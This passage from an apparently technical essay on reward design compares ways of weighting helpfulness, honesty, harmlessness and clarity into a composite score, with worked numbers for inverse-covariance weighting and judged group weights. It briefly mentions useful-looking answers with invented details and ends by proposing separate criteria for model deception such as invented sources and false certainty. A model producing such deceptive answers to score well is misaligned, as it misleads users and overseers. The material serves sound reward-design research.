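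Inverse-covariance weighting can also produce negative weights. Suppose helpfulness correlates at 0.8 with both correctness and clarity, which correlate at 0.5 with each other. The formula then assigns weights of 0.91 to correctness, 0.91 to clarity and −0.45 to helpfulness. An answer that becomes more helpful without becoming more correct or clearer would lose points.

In that example, whitening gives helpfulness a positive weight of 0.42. The weight would be negative if helpfulness had a correlation of 0.7 with each of two criteria that were uncorrelated with each other. CRITIC's weights can't be negative because neither a standard deviation nor 1 minus a correlation can be negative.

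Statistical weights also depend on the answers used to calculate them. With inverse covariance weights, harmlessness accounts for 49% of the composite in the running example. If training reduced the correlation between helpfulness and honesty from 0.9 to 0.3 and the weights stayed the same, harmlessness would account for 58%. Recalculating the weights would bring its share down, but the same improvement would then change the composite by different amounts at different points in training. On a leaderboard, recalculating the weights after adding a few new models could reorder the existing ones even if their ratings had not changed.

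Lower weights have another drawback, even if the correlations are estimated perfectly. Under inverse covariance weighting, an answer that becomes one standard deviation less honest, with no change in helpfulness, loses only 0.53 points instead of 1. The weights are lower because the two criteria usually move together, but this also nearly halves the penalty when they don't, as in the earlier case of useful-looking answers with invented details.

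### Judge importance first, then use the correlations

Most of these objections apply to formulas that set the weight of each quality. A designer can instead choose a weight for each group of criteria and use statistics only to divide that weight within the group.

Designers should group criteria by what they are meant to protect, not by correlation alone. Two paraphrases of the same requirement should share a group. Helpfulness and honesty should share one only if the designer regards both as estimates of the same quality.

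Suppose a designer groups them and decides that the group should account for 60% of the composite's variance and harmlessness for 40%. The analyst averages the two ratings in the group and standardises the result. For uncorrelated groups, effective weights are proportional to the squares of the nominal weights, so the analyst uses square roots:

composite = √0.6 × group score + √0.4 × harmlessness

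The group score then has a weight of about 0.77, and harmlessness has a weight of about 0.63. The group weight is equivalent to a weight of 0.40 on each of the original helpfulness and honesty ratings.

Within the group, statistics can help decide how much to trust each rating. If the two ratings measure the same quality on the same scale and their errors are independent, each should have a weight inversely proportional to its error variance. An honesty rating with twice the error variance of a helpfulness rating would get half the weight. The error variances can be estimated from repeated ratings or several raters, as described in the section on detection.

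A random or trivial criterion has little influence under this approach unless someone assigns it an important role. The designer can also rule out negative weights. Fixed weights still cannot keep the effective weights constant when the answers change and their scores change with them. The developer can keep the weights fixed during training and regularly check the effective weights on new answers.

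*MatrixReward* comes closest to testing this approach, since it combines judged importance with statistics. But it weights criteria individually and recalculates the weights for every prompt, so its results don't show how well fixed group weights would work.

Honesty may still need its own group if the developer values it for more than its usefulness, because averaging it with helpfulness lets a gain in one hide a loss in the other. The developer could group ordinary accuracy with helpfulness and score deception separately, with criteria for invented sources, false claims of certainty and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe.
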